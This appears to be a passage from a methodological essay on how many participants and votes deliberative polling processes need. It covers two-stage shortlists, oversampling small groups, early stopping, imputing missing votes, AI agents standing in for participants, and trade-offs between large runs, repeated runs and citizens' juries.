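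The second stage needs a new sample of participants because the shortlisted statements scored well partly by chance. Suppose that 100 statements all have 80% support, and the organizers keep the 40 with the highest scores. With 120 votes each, those 40 will average about 83.5% in the first stage and fall back to 80% in the second. In an equivalence test between the stages, this drop alone would use up 3.5 points of the five-point margin. The organizers must therefore compare two second-stage votes. Inviting the first participants back would preserve some of the chance effect, and those people would already have seen or written some of the statements.

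The second stage can't show that another first stage would have produced the same shortlist. If true support is spread evenly from 40% to 95%, as in the earlier examples, two first stages voting on the same 250 statements would disagree on about eight of their 40 picks. Organizers can reduce the effect of this on the final list by making the shortlist longer than that list. If they want the 20 most popular statements, a shortlist of 40 will lose one of them in only about one run in five. A longer shortlist doesn't help with ideas that nobody submitted, or with statements that a minority supports strongly, which a ranking by popularity removes before the second vote. To include such statements, organizers have to choose the shortlist by a rule that selects for representation, such as the adaptive method of Halpern and colleagues.

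Having every participant vote on all 40 remaining statements makes it easier to check for minorities. In a sample of 2,500, an opinion group with 5% of the participants casts 125 votes on each statement, compared with six in the running example. The organizers also have each person's votes on all the statements, so they can see who agrees with none of the selected ones.

### More votes from each person

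If each person casts 60 votes instead of 30, half as many people can give each statement the same number of votes. This doesn't halve the cost, because panels charge mostly for time. RAND charges $12.50 per additional adult for five minutes and $25 for ten, and Prolific's fee is a percentage of pay. The organizers save only the six minutes per person that the extra people would have spent on instructions and other questions. In the running example, 500 people spending 14 minutes each use 7,000 minutes instead of 10,000, a saving of 30%.

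Few volunteers would stay that long unprompted. Gelauff had individual data for 113,257 Polis participants, who cast a median of 28 votes in their first session. A quarter cast six or fewer, and a tenth cast at least 136. About 8.5% returned for another session. If people can leave when they like, the additional votes come disproportionately from those who enjoy the task or care most about the subject.

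Paying everyone to finish removes that problem, but tired participants may answer less carefully. The design assumes people judge the sixtieth statement as carefully as the fifth. If one answer in ten becomes a random choice between agree and disagree, measured support for a statement that 80% of people agree with falls to 77%. Two runs with equally tired participants would give similar results, so a stability test would not detect the error. Organizers can detect it by showing statements in random order and comparing each statement's early and late votes.

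The reduction in participants also applies only to votes on separate statements. Cutting the sample from 1,000 participants to 500 leaves a group that makes up 5% of the public with 25 members instead of 50, however many statements each of them judges.

### Recruiting extra members of small groups

A proportional sample needs about 17,000 participants to get 100 votes per statement from a group that makes up 5% of the public. The organizers could instead recruit 833 members of the group and 950 other people, a total of 1,783, which is roughly a tenth as many. If everyone votes on every statement in a shortlist of 40, 100 members of the group are enough.

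The extra members add little precision to the overall result because they make up 47% of the sample but represent 5% of the public, so they get small weights. For estimates of the whole public, the 1,783 people give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,050. NORC reported a design effect of 1.76 for a 2023 survey with additional Black, Hispanic and Asian-American respondents, so its 3,159 responses were about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,800. The 2025 survey mentioned above had nearly the same design effect, so a large design effect doesn't by itself show how much precision was lost to deliberate oversampling.

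Oversampling requires organizers to know who belongs to the group before the vote. They can know this for age, region or religion, but not for the opinion groups that Polis finds afterwards. The panel must also include enough members of the group. Of RAND's 13,000 adults, about 650 would belong to a group of this size, and perhaps 490 of them would respond, which is more than enough for the shortlist but too few for the long list. If the panel doesn't already record the characteristic, organizers must screen almost 17,000 people to find 833 members. Prolific charges nothing extra for the screening criteria it already has, but organizers who write their own must pay a small amount to each person they turn away.

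### Stopping early on statements with a clear margin

A few dozen votes are enough to tell reliably whether a statement far from the cut-off passes, so a process that collects the same number of votes on every statement wastes many on these.

The organizers of the running example could pause when each statement has 60 votes, which uses half of their 30,000 votes. They would settle every statement whose score is at least 12 points from the cut-off and give the remaining votes to the others. If support is spread evenly from 40% to 95%, about 109 of the 250 statements would remain open, and each would finish with almost 200 votes instead of 120. A fixed plan would need about 1,650 participants to get that many votes on each statement. Stopping early adds a small risk, because on average 0.4 statements would be settled on the wrong side of the cut-off.

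The organizers have to set the stopping rule and the number of checks before the vote. If they test a statement at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of votes and stop at the first significant result, they will get a false significant result about 14% of the time when support for the statement is exactly at the cut-off. Using a stricter threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall risk of this error back to 5%.

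Early stopping also assumes that later participants' opinions don't differ from those of the first participants. It is better for selecting options than for measuring how much support they have, because it biases the scores much as routing based on earlier votes does. Organizers who want to publish percentages should measure them in a new sample.

### Predicting the missing votes

In the running example, 88% of the table is empty. A statistical model can estimate how each person would have voted on the statements they did not see, based on their other votes and the votes of similar people. Each statement still has only 120 actual votes, even though the filled-in table shows 1,000.

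There is an honest way to use the predictions. For each statement, the organizers average the predicted votes of all 1,000 participants. They then compare predictions with real votes for the 120 people who voted on it, and correct the average by the typical error. The model must make each of those 120 predictions without using that person's real vote on the statement. If $n$ people voted, $N$ took part and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in real votes that the predictions explain, the effective number of votes is approximately given by

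$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} = \frac{1-R^2}{n} + \frac{R^2}{N}.$$

| Variation explained | Effective votes per statement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 120 |
| 30% | 163 |
| 50% | 214 |
| 90% | 577 |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much precision its predictions add. On a statement with 80% support, a model that predicts "agree" for everyone is right 80% of the time but explains none of the variation in votes, so it adds no precision. A model that is right 85% of the time, and wrongly predicts "agree" as often as it wrongly predicts "disagree", explains about 28% of the variation. Adding its predictions to 120 votes gives an estimate as precise as one from roughly 159 votes, about a third more, at almost no extra cost.

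The correction works only if the people who voted on each statement are a random sample of participants. If the server favors certain people when it shows a statement, the 120 voters may not be typical, and neither may the errors that organizers measure on them. Predictions also tend to make unusual people look like others who voted similarly on a few statements, which can hide the minorities the process is supposed to notice. Halpern and colleagues note that earlier work on filling in missing approval votes mostly concerns how hard the computation is. That work is of limited help in judging how well the known votes predict the missing ones. Organizers can estimate this by hiding a tenth of the real votes and checking how well the model recovers them.

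### AI agents that stand in for people

AI agents can go beyond predicting a person's answers and argue on their behalf about proposals the person has never seen. Anthis and colleagues tested how people feel about being represented this way. They recruited Americans through Prolific with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analyzed the answers of 746 who passed an attention check. Each person tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities, in random order and on different topics. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in a discussion among agents. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

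On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 when they took part directly, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that, compared with the single model, the agents closed 68% of the gap to direct participation in satisfaction and 82% in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire given after each process. The agents closed less of the gap on two other measures of satisfaction, based on the reported effect sizes: about 58% when people compared all three processes at the end, and about 40% in ratings given during the discussions.

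These results measure satisfaction, whereas a sample-size calculation depends on whether the agent votes as the person would. Participants generally said their agent represented them accurately, but the study did not compare agents' votes with people's own votes on the same statements. After a discussion in which an agent represented them, participants' own budgets differed from the ones they had given beforehand by an average of 13.9 percentage points. Some of that difference may be ordinary inconsistency, but an agent that sticks to what the person said in the interview would miss any real change of mind.

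Other evidence on how well simulated people match real ones is mixed. Among the studies Anthis and colleagues cite, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) found that AI representatives predicted individuals' policy choices better than political orientation did, which suggests that an interview gives an agent useful information about a person. Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) found that agents assigned different political positions drifted toward the underlying model's leanings during a debate, which is a reason to collect an agent's votes before it talks to other agents.

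A large number of simulated answers cannot replace a small number of people. In one experiment without human participants, Anthis and colleagues ran 6,000 discussions with five agents each. The 30,000 agents represented only 368 invented characters, so each character appeared about 80 times. Asking the same character again mainly shows how much the agent's answers vary by chance, so the design-effect formula for several people from one country also applies here, with characters in place of countries. Even if all 30,000 answers concerned the same question and a tenth of their variation were chance, they would count as only about 410 independent answers. Anthis and colleagues accounted for this repetition in their analysis of what gives an agent influence. For an estimate of public opinion, even 410 would be far too high, because a language model wrote the characters, and Anthis and colleagues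 say the characters are unlikely to match any real population.

Agents can also make a process look more stable than it is. In another experiment, agents drafted rules for large groups of AI agents working together. They agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round, and 916 of the final policies required human approval for some kinds of action. A second set of runs with the same model and characters would probably give nearly the same result, but that would show only that the model is consistent, not that public opinion is stable.

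The best way to enlarge a sample with agents is therefore to interview real participants, have their agents vote on the statements the participants didn't see, and correct the results with real votes as described above. An agent that matches its person 85% of the time would, like any other model with that accuracy, give 120 real votes the precision of about 159. Interviewing more people would help further, unlike adding agents based on invented characters.

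### One large run, several small ones or a longer discussion

Organizers who can afford 10,000 participants might put them all into one run. In the running example that gives 1,200 votes per statement and a standard error of 1.2 points at 80% support. But the recruitment source and the week's news can also shift the result. Suppose that such conditions typically move support by three points from run to run. The total error for one run is then about

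$$\sqrt{1.2^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$$

points. If the organizers divide the same people among three runs under different conditions and average the results, the error falls to 2.1 points. With ten runs of 1,000 it is 1.5. The sampling error is the same in all three plans, but the effect of the conditions partly cancels out when there are several runs. This assumes that the runs share the same statements and that the conditions, including the panel, really do vary.

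Repetition also lets the organizers measure how much conditions matter, which they can't do with a single run. Repeating the second stage of a two-stage design takes little work, because the list is fixed and the analysis can be reused. Repeating the first stage takes more, since someone has to moderate new submissions each time, but it is the only way to find out whether other people would have put the same ideas on the shortlist.

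A few small runs can't establish much on their own, however. If three independent groups all reach the same conclusion, the organizers can be 95% confident only that at least 37% of such groups would reach it. If ten out of ten groups agree, the figure rises to 74%.

A process can instead spend its money on hearing fewer people in greater depth. A citizens' jury of 40 people who each spend 40 hours takes 1,600 hours of participants' time, as much as 9,600 ten-minute sessions. At $12 an hour, their pay comes to $19,200. USC's *Welcome to the Understanding America Study* describes a panel that pays its members $20 for half an hour, and at that rate the jury's pay would be $64,000. Facilitators, experts, travel and rooms add to the cost. The jury's estimate of public support would be less precise than that of the cheapest opt-in survey, and its members influence one another.

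Jurors have time to discover that two popular rules conflict, or that people agree with a statement because they read it in different ways. A vote by 26,000 people who each spend eight seconds on a statement would measure its support precisely without revealing such a misunderstanding. If the budget allows both a jury and a large vote, the jury should meet between the two stages, so it can rewrite unclear statements on the shortlist before anyone pays for a precise vote on them. The first-stage scores no longer apply to a rewritten statement, which is another reason to measure support in a fresh sample.
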